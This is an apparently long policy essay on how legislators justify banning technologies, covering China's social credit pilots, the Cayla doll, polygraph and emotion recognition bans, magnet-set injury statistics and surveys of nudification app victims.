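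Some Chinese cities did try scoring systems closer to the popular image of social credit. Brussee reports in *China's social credit score* that Suining deducted points for petitioning the government and commenting online, and Rongcheng for littering or jaywalking. Official media criticised many of these pilots, and by 2019 the central government had made clear that cities could not punish people for low scores.

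The surviving city scores are voluntary and resemble airline loyalty schemes. MERICS found that about 5% of people in Xiamen and 1.5% in Wuhu had activated an account. Officials often kept records in Excel, and people, not algorithms, made the important decisions. Alibaba's Sesame Credit, a commercial score that foreigners often confuse with the government's system, did not impose sanctions for a low score either, according to DigiChina's *China’s ‘Social Credit System’ Isn’t What It Sometimes Seems—So Far*.

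The Chinese system has still been used for serious abuses, none of which required a sophisticated score. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that taught in Mandarin. Some schools elsewhere refused to admit children whose parents were on the debtors' list. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient.

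Much of the Chinese system would fall outside the European ban, because Article 5(1)(c) generally doesn't apply to ratings of companies, and an official who adds a name to a spreadsheet is not using AI. Suining's scheme comes closer to being covered if software calculated the points. China is therefore weak evidence that governments were already using AI to score whole populations, but better evidence that some officials would like to, since several cities tried to score everyday behaviour until their superiors stopped them.

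The system has also changed since MERICS last updated its study in May 2022. In March 2025 the Chinese leadership issued 23 measures that emphasise unified rules for companies, public bodies and individuals, according to China Briefing's *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. The law firm CMS reports a further plan, from April 2026, to unify how companies' credit status is evaluated. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* shows that China's legislature had not enacted a national law on social credit as of January 2026. These plans make the system less fragmented, but they are not evidence of a single score for citizens.

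### The doll that Germany treated as a bug

In 2017, Germany applied a much older privacy ban to a companion product, the talking doll My Friend Cayla. The doll used Bluetooth to connect to an app and, through the app, to the internet. The Bundesnetzagentur (2017), which enforces German telecommunications law, declared it a concealed surveillance device and had it taken off the market. The agency cited no case of anyone using the doll to spy on a child.

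Section 90 of Germany's Telecommunications Act prohibited transmitters disguised as everyday objects if they were particularly suitable for listening to people secretly. *Mit Schirm, Charme und Kamera*, by Möllers, Vogelgesang and colleagues, traces the rule to a 1986 law against miniature Cold War bugs. Owning such a device was punishable by up to two years in prison, even if the owner never recorded anyone. The Federal Network Agency therefore had to show only that the doll Cayla was a prohibited transmitter.

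Its evidence was therefore about what the doll could do. Cayla could record a child or anyone else in the room and transmit the conversation without the parents' knowledge. A company could use it to advertise to the child. If the maker had not secured the Bluetooth connection, a stranger nearby could listen in. An engineer can check for these capabilities by examining one doll, which is far easier than finding out how many strangers had listened to children.

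The definition leaves out many devices that threaten privacy just as much. Möllers and colleagues explain that a bug was legal if it was not disguised as something else. A pen with a hidden camera was legal if it saved its pictures to a memory card instead of transmitting them. Baby monitors and mobile phones were legal because people recognise them. A toymaker could presumably have complied by making it obvious that the doll was listening.

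It is less clear whether Cayla fitted the definition. In *§ 90 TKG*, Schwenke (2017) examined how far the ban on "mini-spies" applies to smart devices. Since 2012, the ban had covered only devices both suitable and intended for secret recording. Legislators had wanted to spare devices with a legitimate purpose, and Cayla's obvious purpose was to chat with children. In its English announcement, the agency mentioned suitability but not intention.

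The agency had relied on a legal opinion by Stefan Hessel, according to the law firm reuschlaw. In a paper with Möllers and others, Hessel also argued that anyone who hides a recording function in an everyday object intends people not to notice it. Otherwise, they reasoned, the maker of a spy pen could avoid the ban by calling it a pocket scanner. This argument is sensible for pens but fits a talking doll less well, because the doll needs a microphone to hold a conversation and the buyer knows that it talks. However, the law also protected visiting friends, who might not know that the doll was transmitting.

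The agency told parents to destroy the doll but did not plan to take action against them. It later applied the same rule to children's smartwatches, as CMS's *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?* reports. In the United States, privacy and consumer groups, including EPIC, had complained about Cayla to the Federal Trade Commission. When Germany acted, the Commission had taken no action and shops were still selling the doll, according to EPIC's *German Agency Tells Parents to Destroy "My Friend Cayla" Dolls* (2017).

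### Laws on child-like sex dolls and robots

Several countries have banned sex dolls that resemble children. Australia made possession a crime in 2019, and its law covers other objects as well as dolls, so it includes robots. Germany passed a ban in 2021. Legislators have justified such laws by citing both the harm the laws might prevent and the rights of children.

The argument from harm is that using these products could make a person more likely to abuse a real child. Some opponents of a ban suggest that the products could instead divert people from offending. Research reviews have found little direct evidence for either claim.

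Better evidence would be hard to get. People who answer surveys about owning such a doll may differ from those who don't, and in a country with a ban they would be admitting to a crime. Comparing owners with other people could not easily separate the doll's effects from differences that existed beforehand, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show that the products are safe. A legislature that bans them to prevent abuse is acting because the possible harm is terrible, without knowing how likely it is.

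Supporters of a ban on grounds of rights argue that sexual companion robots made to look like children degrade children as a group by presenting them as sexual objects, whether or not owners go on to offend. But they have to explain whose right an owner violates if the robot depicts no actual child. When a manufacturer copies a real child's appearance, the right at stake is clearly that child's right to privacy and dignity. In other cases, supporters have to rely on a broader idea of dignity that belongs to children collectively.

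American courts have been wary of bans on speech that has no identifiable victim. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appeared to show children but were made without real children. The government argued that such images could encourage abuse, but the court called that link "contingent and indirect". The case was about images, which the US Constitution protects as speech, so it doesn't settle whether a state may ban a physical product.

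### Whether rights-based bans can be tested

Critics complain that no evidence could count against a ban of this kind. Accuracy tests can weaken part of the case against emotion recognition, but it is hard to imagine an experiment showing that social scoring respects human dignity. A legislature could therefore ban almost anything it finds distasteful by calling it an affront to dignity, and people disagree about what dignity requires.

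Another complaint is that these bans are symbolic. Brussee argues that foreigners often use China's system as a metaphor for their fears about technology, and that their attention to a largely fictional score distracts them from real surveillance. The lack of enforcement cases doesn't show whether the scoring ban is symbolic, because the ban may have deterred people or there may have been nobody to deter. Evidence that companies had withdrawn products or public bodies had cancelled projects would help show which is true.

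Some lawyers doubted that the draft ban on social scoring would work. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, predicted that sellers would blame their customers for any bad treatment, while customers would say the score had not been decisive. They also asked what counts as an unrelated setting. Credit card records and welfare payments both involve money, so an authority might treat them as related. They wrote that the draft's separate bans on manipulation might lead a cynic to think the Commission cared more about "rhetorical value than practical effect".

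The final Act and the guidelines deal with some of this. A score now counts even if one organisation produces it and another uses it. An official's involvement does not exempt the practice if the AI played a sufficiently important part in the decision. But under the guidelines, what counts as an unrelated setting is still decided case by case.

Defenders of rights-based bans reply that dignity and equality do not depend on injury counts. If a city reserved the front seats of its buses for one race, the passengers at the back would arrive at the same time and in the same health, but the rule would still wrong them, and a study that found no injuries would be no reason to keep it. Similarly, a welfare agency that investigates people because their spouses are foreign treats them as less than equal, whether or not they lose anything by it.

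This is a good answer to anyone who demands injury figures, but legislators still need to know whether agencies select people this way and what happens to those people afterwards. The evidence they need also depends on which right they rely on. EU law treats human dignity as inviolable, but it allows governments to limit privacy when this is necessary and proportionate. A ban that rests on privacy alone therefore needs evidence that the practice goes beyond those limits.

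Article 5(1)(c) avoids part of the problem by including the word "unjustified" in the definition. Hardly anyone would defend unjustified treatment, so this part of the ban can't easily be too broad. But it leaves the authorities to decide whether each tax office or insurer had a good enough reason for its score. Until they and the courts have decided some cases, companies whose scoring is borderline will find it hard to know whether it is legal.

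## Showing that a product does not work, from lie detectors to emotion recognition

Validity is a more concrete ground for a ban than dignity because researchers can test whether a product works. For example, they can try a lie detector on people who are lying and people who are telling the truth, and count its mistakes.

Buyers can sometimes tell for themselves that a product does not work. People who bought prosthetic hair fibres could see that they were still bald. But an employer who tests job applicants for honesty rarely finds out about the test's errors. If an examiner labels an honest applicant a liar, the employer hires someone else and never learns that the first applicant was honest.

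An applicant misjudged by a lie detector or emotion recognition system knows that the result is wrong but can't prove it. A driver accused of speeding can produce a witness or question the camera's calibration, but someone accused of hiding anger or a guilty secret can only deny it, as a guilty person would. A government that wants to ban such a test therefore needs evidence that the test is often wrong and that organisations act on the results against people who can't effectively object.

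### The American ban on lie detectors at work

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating during questioning. When employers screened applicants, the examiner usually mixed relevant questions, such as whether the applicant had ever stolen from an employer, with neutral ones, and took a stronger reaction to the relevant questions as a sign of lying. The instrument measures these reactions well, but fear, anger and embarrassment can also cause them, and an honest person may be nervous when asked about theft.

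In March 1983 President Reagan authorised federal agencies to make employees take polygraph tests during investigations of leaks. A House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's scientific advisory agency, to review the research, and the Office published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) that November. The reviewers considered only whether the test worked, not privacy or ethics.

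The Office of Technology Assessment found ten studies of polygraph tests in real criminal investigations that met minimum scientific standards. On average, examiners correctly identified 86% of guilty people and 76% of innocent people, and wrongly judged 19% of innocent people deceptive. The other results were inconclusive. The share of innocent people judged deceptive varied widely between studies, from none to 75%. The office concluded that the polygraph did better than chance in criminal investigations, but with considerable error rates.

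The reviewers found only four studies relevant to employee screening, and none had tested the uses the administration was proposing. They therefore concluded that nobody had shown that screening works, which is a weaker finding than that it doesn't work. Congress still had to decide which side should bear the burden of proof.

The review was about federal employees, but private employers gave most of the roughly two million polygraph tests that Americans took each year. According to the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), about 70% of private-sector tests were for applicants and another 15% were random checks on staff. The committee found no credible study validating the typical test. One witness calculated that at least 400,000 honest workers a year were labelled deceptive and suffered for it at work. That is a fifth of all the tests,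 close to the average error rate for innocent people in the criminal studies. The committee itself estimated that the law would save 100,000 to 300,000 people from wrongly losing a job opportunity, but it admitted that the estimates it had received varied widely.

The committee also looked at the twelve states that already prohibited most private employers from requiring or requesting a polygraph test. It received no evidence that businesses there lost more to dishonest staff than businesses elsewhere. This weakens employers' claim that they needed the polygraph, though a comparison of similar businesses would have been stronger evidence.

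The committee proposed to ban tests with "little or no evidence of validity" and regulate tests with some evidence. Employers would have to stop using the polygraph for screening, but they could still use it to investigate a particular theft.

The U.S. Congress' *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1988) prohibits most private employers from requiring, requesting or even suggesting a lie-detector test. They may not use the results of one either. The exceptions are wider than the committee had proposed:

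| Who is exempt | What the Act allows |
|---|---|
| Federal, state and local governments | Any lie-detector test of their own staff and applicants |
| Some defence, intelligence and FBI contractors | Tests by the federal government for intelligence or counterintelligence purposes |
| Private employers investigating a loss such as theft | Polygraph tests of employees who had access to the property and whom the employer reasonably suspects |
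| Security firms | Polygraph tests of applicants who would guard cash, power plants, water supplies and similar assets |
| Companies that make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs | Polygraph tests of applicants with direct access to the drugs, and of employees during an investigation |

A private employer using one of the last three exceptions cannot dismiss or reject someone on the polygraph result alone.

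The exceptions for security firms and drug companies don't fit the committee's reasoning, because they allow employers to screen applicants, the use with the least evidence behind it. The polygraph is no more accurate for more dangerous jobs, although legislators probably worried more about a dishonest guard at a nuclear plant than about one in a shoe shop.

The ban also covers devices about which Congress had no evidence. A "lie detector" under the Act includes voice stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give an opinion on a person's honesty. The committee wanted this definition to cover future inventions. An AI system that claimed to detect dishonest applicants from their voices might well fall within it. If so, its maker would have to persuade Congress to change the law, even if the system worked well.

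### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Government agencies kept screening their own staff with polygraphs. The Department of Energy, which runs nuclear weapons laboratories, later asked for a scientific review, which the National Research Council published as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). An expert panel judged 57 studies good enough to use, although most fell below the standard American research funders normally expect. The panel concluded that tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", and that accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower.

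The panel imagined a government that tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. Examiners must choose how strong a reaction counts as a failure, so the panel compared a setting that fails people for weaker reactions with one that fails them only for strong reactions.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
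| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Innocent share of those who fail | 99.5% | 95% |

The sensitive setting catches 80% of the spies and fails 16% of innocent employees. There are 9,990 innocent employees, so 1,598 of them fail, and somebody who fails has only about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy.

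The strict setting classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. An official who declared everyone innocent without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. A seller's claim that a product is "99% accurate" is therefore almost meaningless unless the buyer also knows how common the thing being detected is.

How far a failed test can be trusted depends on the base rate, which is the share of people tested who are guilty. If half of 10,000 criminal suspects were guilty, a lie detector at the sensitive setting would flag 4,000 guilty people and about 800 innocent ones, so five out of six people flagged would be guilty. The same test can be fairly informative about a short list of suspects but nearly useless for finding a spy in a large workforce, where almost everyone tested is innocent.

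Dishonest shop assistants are more common than spies, so the example overstates the problem for private employers. Suppose that one applicant in 20 is dishonest. Among 10,000 applicants, the test at its sensitive setting would fail 400 dishonest people and 1,520 honest ones, so almost four-fifths of those who failed would be honest. But the dishonest share would fall from 5% of all applicants to just over 1% of those who passed. An employer with plenty of applicants might still want to use the test, because nearly all the harm from its errors falls on the honest people it rejects. That is a good reason not to let employers decide whether to use it, even if the polygraph works this well in screening, which is a generous assumption.

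A low base rate alone does not justify a ban. Doctors also screen healthy people for rare diseases and get many false alarms, but they can normally follow up with a more accurate test. The panel pointed out that no such test exists for lying. It recommended that any agency that used the polygraph treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

Defenders of the polygraph say that it deters wrongdoers and makes guilty people confess. One examiner quoted by the Senate committee called it "the best confession-getter since the cattle-prod". The panel thought the defenders were probably right to some extent, but the effect depends on people believing in the machine, so a convincing fake might do much the same.

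The Department of Energy eventually gave up most of this polygraph screening, although no law forbade it. In October 2006 it stopped testing applicants and employees unless there was a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007).

### What a face shows about an emotion

Like the polygraph, emotion recognition software measures something physical and infers a state of mind from it. A camera system might detect lowered eyebrows and pressed lips, match them to a pattern it learned from labelled pictures, and report that the person is angry. Other systems use the voice, typing rhythm, heart rate or brain activity.

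Much of the research on faces goes back to the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (2026) describes how they photographed people around the world and asked members of different cultures to match the faces to words for six basic emotions. People in very different places largely agreed on the matches. Ekman later sat on the panel that reviewed the polygraph, according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002).

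The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists challenged this view in a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. The five started with different theories of emotion. They spent more than two years examining over a thousand studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in adults from different cultures, children and people born blind. Some studies recorded people's facial movements when they felt an emotion, and others asked observers to say what emotion a face showed.

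The reviewers found that angry people scowl only about 30% of the time, though this is more often than chance would predict. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. So a camera that detected every scowl would still miss most angry people and mislabel some people who are only concentrating. The reviewers also criticised experiments in which observers match faces to a short list of emotions, because observers agree much less when they describe a face in their own words.

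Barrett and her colleagues identified three weaknesses in the research. Reliability was limited, because the same emotion does not consistently produce the same facial expression. Specificity was lacking, because the same expression can go with several emotions or none. It was also unclear how far the results could be generalised, because researchers had not done enough to account for culture and context. Barrett's team concluded that software might detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019).

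Barrett later studied photographs of professional actors portraying emotions. The actors used a variety of faces for the same emotion, and similar faces did not reliably go with the same emotion, according to Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*. If each emotion had its own expression, the actors should have scowled whenever they portrayed anger and only then. However, actors may avoid obvious expressions because they look like bad acting, and a photograph leaves out movement and voice.

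But there is also substantial evidence that facial expressions are far from arbitrary. *Is Micro-expression Ethnic Leaning?* (2025) describes research by Cowen and colleagues, who used data from 144 countries to study how facial expressions vary with social settings such as weddings, fireworks and sporting events. They found that 70% of the associations between setting and expression were consistent across twelve world regions. These are averages over many people, however, so an employer can't use them to tell what one employee feels during one meeting.

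Researchers were still working on culture and context in 2025 and 2026. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) examines the pictures that software learns from. A deliberate smile moves differently from a spontaneous one, so a system can do well on posed pictures and badly on real conversations. *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* recommends testing a system on a database it did not learn from, because neural networks can pick up irrelevant features of their training pictures.

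Other researchers are trying to correct for cultural differences. *Beyond Universality* (2026) presents a new dataset and a way of adapting software to them. *Is Micro-expression Ethnic Leaning?* adds ethnic labels to a database of very brief facial movements so that its model can take ethnicity into account. That might improve accuracy, but an employer using such a system would have to enter each worker's ethnicity or have the software infer it from the worker's face. Article 5(1)(g) separately prohibits using biometric data to infer a person's race.

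All this work supports the view that software doesn't automatically generalise from one group of people to another. Legislators can learn much less from it about how often a call-centre system misreads staff, because it relies on collections of faces rather than people at work.

### The EU's reasons for its ban

The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include a ban on emotion recognition at work, so the Commission did not have to justify one in its impact assessment. The European Parliament added the ban in its June 2023 amendments, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

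The legislators gave their reasons in Recital 44 of the Act's preamble. They cited "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and listed limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and her colleagues had found the same three weaknesses, described in almost the same words, in research on facial expressions. The legislators applied these criticisms to all AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, including voices and heartbeats.

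The review of faces cannot support that wider claim by itself, because evidence that a scowl is ambiguous does not prove that a trembling voice is too. The polygraph research is better evidence about heart rate and sweating, because it showed that many different states of mind can produce the same physical reaction.

When the European Commission explained the ban in its 2025 guidelines, it wrote that people often doubt the accuracy of emotion recognition. The footnote cites a July 2019 blog post by Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union and notes that the post is about Barrett's review. It cites no test of an AI system and nothing more recent. This record is much thinner than the 45,000 pages on asbestos, though the legislators had already passed the law by then and may have read much more. Citing the review indirectly doesn't weaken it, but the post came out on the same day as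 the review and could not take account of later research.

There was better evidence that organisations used such systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the law by using AI to analyse customers' and employees' emotions from their voices, and told the bank to stop. The authority stressed that employees are in a vulnerable position, which is also the legislators' main reason for banning the practice at work. Opponents of a category ban can also cite the case, because the authority stopped the bank without one.

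### Why the ban stops at work and school

The Commission's guidelines allow emotion recognition in some settings and forbid it in others, although software that misreads an employee's face will presumably misread a customer's as well. A call centre may use voice analysis to detect angry callers but not angry staff. A supermarket may use cameras to infer that a shopper is about to commit a robbery, provided it does not track its employees. A language app may read the emotions of someone learning at home, but a school may not require its pupils to use it.

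The legislators point to the imbalance of power. A customer who dislikes an advertising screen that reads faces can shop elsewhere, while an employee who objects may lose a job or a promotion. This argument is convincing for advertising but less so for the supermarket, because the suspected robber may not know about the system and has no obvious way to challenge it.

If weak science and unequal power justify banning emotion recognition in an office, they seem to justify banning it in a police interview room. An asylum seeker has less power than most employees and far more to lose from a false reading. The EU's data protection bodies asked for a general ban with exceptions for purposes such as health and research, and Parliament's 2023 amendments would have banned emotion recognition in law enforcement and border management. The final Act instead classes those systems as high-risk, and the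 Commission declined to widen the ban in 2026.

Accuracy also doesn't easily explain why employers are allowed to use software that infers employees' moods from the words they write, but not from the way they type. Privacy explains the difference better, because people can choose their words in an email, but most have little control over their typing rhythm or the tension in their voices.

### Medical and safety uses

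The exemptions for medical and safety uses look odd if the technology doesn't work. Part of the explanation is that the medical exemption covers only devices certified under EU medical rules, which impose separate requirements. A doctor can also compare the software's reading with an interview and the patient's history.

Patients may also benefit from the reading, whereas an employee usually gains nothing when a manager knows they are bored. One of the Commission's examples is software that helps autistic employees or students understand other people's emotions. The user can ignore a reading that seems wrong, but a bad one could still mislead someone who relies on the software because they find faces hard to interpret. The colleagues whose faces it reads may never have agreed to it.

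Medical systems also have to work for different groups of people. In *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, Sadeghi, Schindler-Gmelch and colleagues (2026) investigate whether facial signs of depression from a German clinical trial carry over to a separate dataset. A clinic needs to know this before it relies on such signs, and its exemption from the ban doesn't show that they carry over.

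The Commission interprets the exemptions narrowly. An employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression, or to monitor stress in general. An employer may measure the stress of someone handling dangerous chemicals, but may not use the results to judge that person's performance. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. The American polygraph law, by contrast, lets private employers test staff when they suspect theft.

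Pain and fatigue are not emotions under the AI Act, so a system that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep needs no exemption. Wolters Kluwer describes a headband that measures brain waves and sounds an alert when the wearer briefly nods off. Stress is harder to classify as an emotion or a physical state.

Developers see other worthwhile uses that the ban prevents. Software that tracks the emotional tone of video calls could help remote teams notice a conflict early, and some backers of brain-monitoring headsets say the devices could make workers happier and more productive. The Commission allows systems that help staff practise their skills, but only if the results don't reach human resources or affect promotion. A company that monitored real meetings for tension would break the law even if its employees liked the idea.

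Supporters of the technology can also point out that managers often misread faces. An interviewer who rejects someone for looking shifty is using an unvalidated method, yet no one proposes banning interviews. But a different interviewer may like the same applicant, whereas software sold to hundreds of employers can repeat the same mistake each time that person applies for a job. It can also monitor people all day, which managers don't have time to do. If a fair trial showed that the software made fewer and less biased errors than managers, the argument from accuracy would favour the software.

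### If the software became accurate

Even a perfect system would stay illegal at work, though the legislators' reasons for the ban might no longer be good ones.

It would be hard to know whether an emotion recognition system had become accurate. Developers typically score the software against the labels observers gave to pictures, or against the emotion an actor was trying to show. A system could match all those labels and still be wrong about what people felt. The polygraph panel had a similar problem because many studies of real investigations lacked independent proof of who had lied.

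Greater accuracy might also require more surveillance. If a face reveals little without context, a better system would need data on what the person was saying, what had just happened and perhaps their heart rate. It might then misjudge fewer employees, but it would collect much more information about all of them.

If such a system did work, the validity argument would disappear, but the privacy argument would become stronger. Few people would want their manager to always know when they were bored by a presentation or disliked the presenter. The legislators called these systems intrusive as well as unreliable, so they could still defend the ban on grounds of rights.

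The American ban depends more on validity. The Senate committee mentioned privacy, but it decided which tests to prohibit based on the evidence behind them. If a lie detector passed rigorous trials in screening, the committee's reasoning would favour letting employers use it with safeguards.

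## Counting injuries from magnet sets and nudification apps

Many bans target products that have already hurt people, so they need no theory of dignity and no accuracy test. The case for such a ban usually starts with individual reports, such as a surgeon's account of a child with a torn bowel. These show that an injury can happen but not how often, so officials estimate a national rate from more systematic counts, such as hospital records or calls to a hotline. They also have to link the injuries to the product they want to ban rather than to something similar.

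### Magnets that clamp together inside a child

Around 2009, American companies began selling sets of 100 to 200 magnetic balls, each about five millimetres across, as desk toys for adults. Small children put the balls in their mouths, and some teenagers swallowed them while using them as fake tongue piercings. Two swallowed balls can attract each other through the walls of the intestine and cut off the blood supply to the tissue between them, which can make a hole in the bowel. Doctors may miss the injury at first because the symptoms look like those of a stomach virus.

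American rules already kept magnets this small and strong out of toys for children under 14. In October 2014 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household products, extended the limit to sets sold to adults. Any magnet small enough to swallow had to score 50 or less on an index of magnetic strength, and the balls in these sets scored 400 to 500. The rule was formally a design requirement, but it effectively banned sets of small, powerful magnets.

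The agency had received about 100 reports directly, 87 of them about children under 12. These reports often identified the product involved, but the agency couldn't tell what share of all injuries they represented. It based its national estimate on records from a representative sample of emergency rooms. Staff searched the records for phrases such as "magnetic ball" and found 86 relevant cases between January 2009 and June 2012. They scaled these up to about 610 emergency-room visits a year, so each record represented roughly 25 visits. Adding injuries treated by other doctors brought the total to about 900 a year, and the agency estimated that preventing them would be worth $28.6 million.

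Companies sold about 2.7 million sets from 2009 to 2012, or roughly 800 sets for every injury. However, only nine of the 86 records definitely involved the sets. In the other 77, staff thought the magnets might have come from a set. Counting only the nine would lower the rate to about one injury for every 8,000 sets.

### Why a court set the rule aside

One seller, Zen Magnets, sued, and the Tenth Circuit set the rule aside by two votes to one in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2016). The judges accepted the sampling method but not the 77 uncertain cases. "Almost anything is 'possible'", they wrote, and they could not tell where between 90 and 900 the true number lay.

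They also objected to the period the agency used to estimate the rule's benefits. In May 2012 the agency began pressing the leading sellers to stop selling the sets, and by July ten of the thirteen had agreed. Sales fell to fewer than 25,000 sets a year. Over the next eighteen months, estimated emergency-room visits fell by about 100 a year, but the agency used only data from before the decline. It argued that those years showed what the market would look like without its intervention. That is a reasonable starting point, since new sellers could replace the ones that had left, but the agency didn't explain why enforcing the existing toy rules could not keep injuries down.

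Sales had fallen by more than 95% and the agency thought a set lasted about a year, yet visits fell by only about a sixth. Families may have kept old sets for longer, or many of the 77 uncertain cases may have involved other magnets, but the sample was too small to tell.

The agency had also ignored some of what buyers would lose. Physicists and teachers had written that they used the balls to demonstrate things such as the structure of proteins. The agency referred only to "some unknown quantity of lost utility" and did not examine whether larger magnets would do instead.

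The dissenting judge, Robert Bacharach, thought the evidence of injury was sufficient and cited sources that considered the agency's data a serious underestimate, according to Christophi, who covered the ruling for Courthouse News. He may have been right about the danger, but the consumer safety law, like the old chemicals law, required the agency to choose the least burdensome adequate measure and to show that its benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its costs. Those requirements are hard to meet when the injury estimate could be ten times too high.

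### What happened when the magnets came back

The court had created something close to an experiment, because the sets left the market and then returned. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) gives these estimates of emergency-room visits after someone swallowed a magnet. The estimates exclude products that staff could identify as outside the new rule, such as kitchen magnets.

| Period | Status of magnet sets | Visits per year |
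|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | On sale, until most leading sellers stopped in 2012 | 2,300 |
| 2014–2016 | Rule announced in October 2014 and in force from April 2015 until November 2016 | 1,300 |
| 2017–2021 | Legal again | 2,400 |

The agency's chair wrote in *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn Saric* that the data "removes any doubt" that a rule of this kind is uniquely effective. The reversal is good evidence, because a gradual change, such as parents becoming more careful, might explain why injuries fell but not why they rose again after judges had criticised the agency's statistics.

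Poison centres recorded the same pattern, with cases falling from 418 a year in 2008–2011 to 281 in 2012–2017, according to Physician's Weekly. After the sets returned, cases rose by nearly 450%, according to Safety+Health's *Cases of children ingesting high-powered magnets soar nearly 450%, study shows*. The study's totals imply a rise of perhaps 300% to 400%, so the 450% may be the new level as a percentage of the old one, not the increase. Either way, the rise was much steeper than in emergency rooms. Publicity can raise the number of calls even if children swallow no more magnets, because parents who have heard that magnets are dangerous are more likely to call.

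The record is weaker evidence about the 2014 rule itself. *Trends of Magnet Ingestion in Children, an Ironic Attraction*, which used the same emergency-room system, found that visits peaked at 3,167 in 2012 and fell to 1,907 in 2015. Much of that fall therefore came before the rule took effect. The estimates are also imprecise, with plausible ranges of 1,612 to 4,723 visits for 2012 and 1,062 to 2,752 for 2015. Taking the sets off the market probably reduced injuries, but these estimates can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the earlier recalls and negotiated withdrawals.

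Emergency rooms treated about 26,600 people for swallowing magnets from 2010 to 2021, but in three-quarters of cases staff could not identify the type of magnet. Of the identified magnets, 79% were types the new rule would cover. The agency argued that the rest were probably similar. That is plausible, but a parent may be more likely to name an unusual toy than an ordinary fridge magnet, so the share among unidentified magnets could be lower.

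Other countries' experience doesn't settle the question. *Paediatric magnet ingestion persists worldwide despite increasing regulatory policies* (2025) reviewed 96 studies and found too little data to judge any single type of regulation. In a press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group (2025), one of the researchers still called for magnets to come off the market, because removing them was "linked to" fewer injuries. These positions are compatible, since a government may reasonably act on a likely effect that nobody has measured precisely.

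### How the agency repaired its case

When the CPSC tried again in 2022, its main calculation counted only injuries it could clearly link to products the rule would cover, and it no longer relied mainly on the before-and-after comparison. Even without the cases involving unidentified magnets, the total was more than 700 medically treated injuries a year from 2017 to 2021, which cost society $51.8 million a year. The unidentified cases would have added $167.9 million.

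The agency put the cost of the rule, including the enjoyment buyers would lose, at $2 million to $35 million a year. For its benefits to match its cost, the rule would need to prevent between 4% and about two-thirds of the harm the agency had counted. The new rule exempted magnets sold solely to teachers, researchers and other professionals for their work, which dealt with the earlier complaint about lost uses.

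Hobby groups sued, arguing among other things that the rise after 2016 was only a correlation. The Tenth Circuit upheld the rule in *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025). The judges said the agency had used the trend only to explain why many unidentified magnets probably came from these products. The groups also pointed out that children were swallowing more small objects of every kind, but the judges noted that the rise in magnet cases began earlier. They accepted that the data were imperfect, because an emergency doctor needs to know that a child has swallowed a magnet but has little reason to record the brand.

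The opinion makes one serious error about the injuries, saying that nearly 10% of the children in a study of roughly 600 cases died. According to the CPSC's account of that study, nearly 10% had complications such as a perforated bowel. Many of the injuries in the study were still serious, since 46% of the patients needed a procedure such as endoscopy or surgery. The CPSC knew of seven deaths in total from swallowing such magnets, two of them outside the United States.

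### What counts as a case of nudification

In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a nudification app to turn ordinary photographs of more than twenty girls from local schools into realistic nudes, and shared them. Cases like this leave little doubt about causation, unlike harms that are harder to attribute, because the fake picture the app produces is itself the injury.

Victims of nudification apps are much harder to count than children injured by magnets, because a woman may never learn that a colleague has made a fake nude of her, while a child with a perforated bowel ends up in hospital. Investigators can also rarely tell from the picture which program made it, the same problem they had with the unidentified magnets.

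Surveys are one way to estimate the number of victims. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for its 2025 report *Deepfake Nudes & Young People*. One in eight knew someone who had been a target, and one in 17 reported being a target themselves. UNICEF used household surveys in eleven countries to estimate that at least 1.2 million children had been victims in the past year.

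The share of respondents who know a victim is easy to misuse because many people can know the same victim. If everyone in a school of 500 has heard about one girl, every pupil knows a victim, although only one in 500 is a victim. The share who say they are victims themselves avoids this problem, but it misses people who don't know about the pictures or are ashamed to mention them. It can also be too high because, as with the polygraph, a few false positives can make up much of the total when true cases are rare. If two respondents in every hundred wrongly said they were victims, because they misread the question or were joking, they would account for a third of the victims Thorn found.

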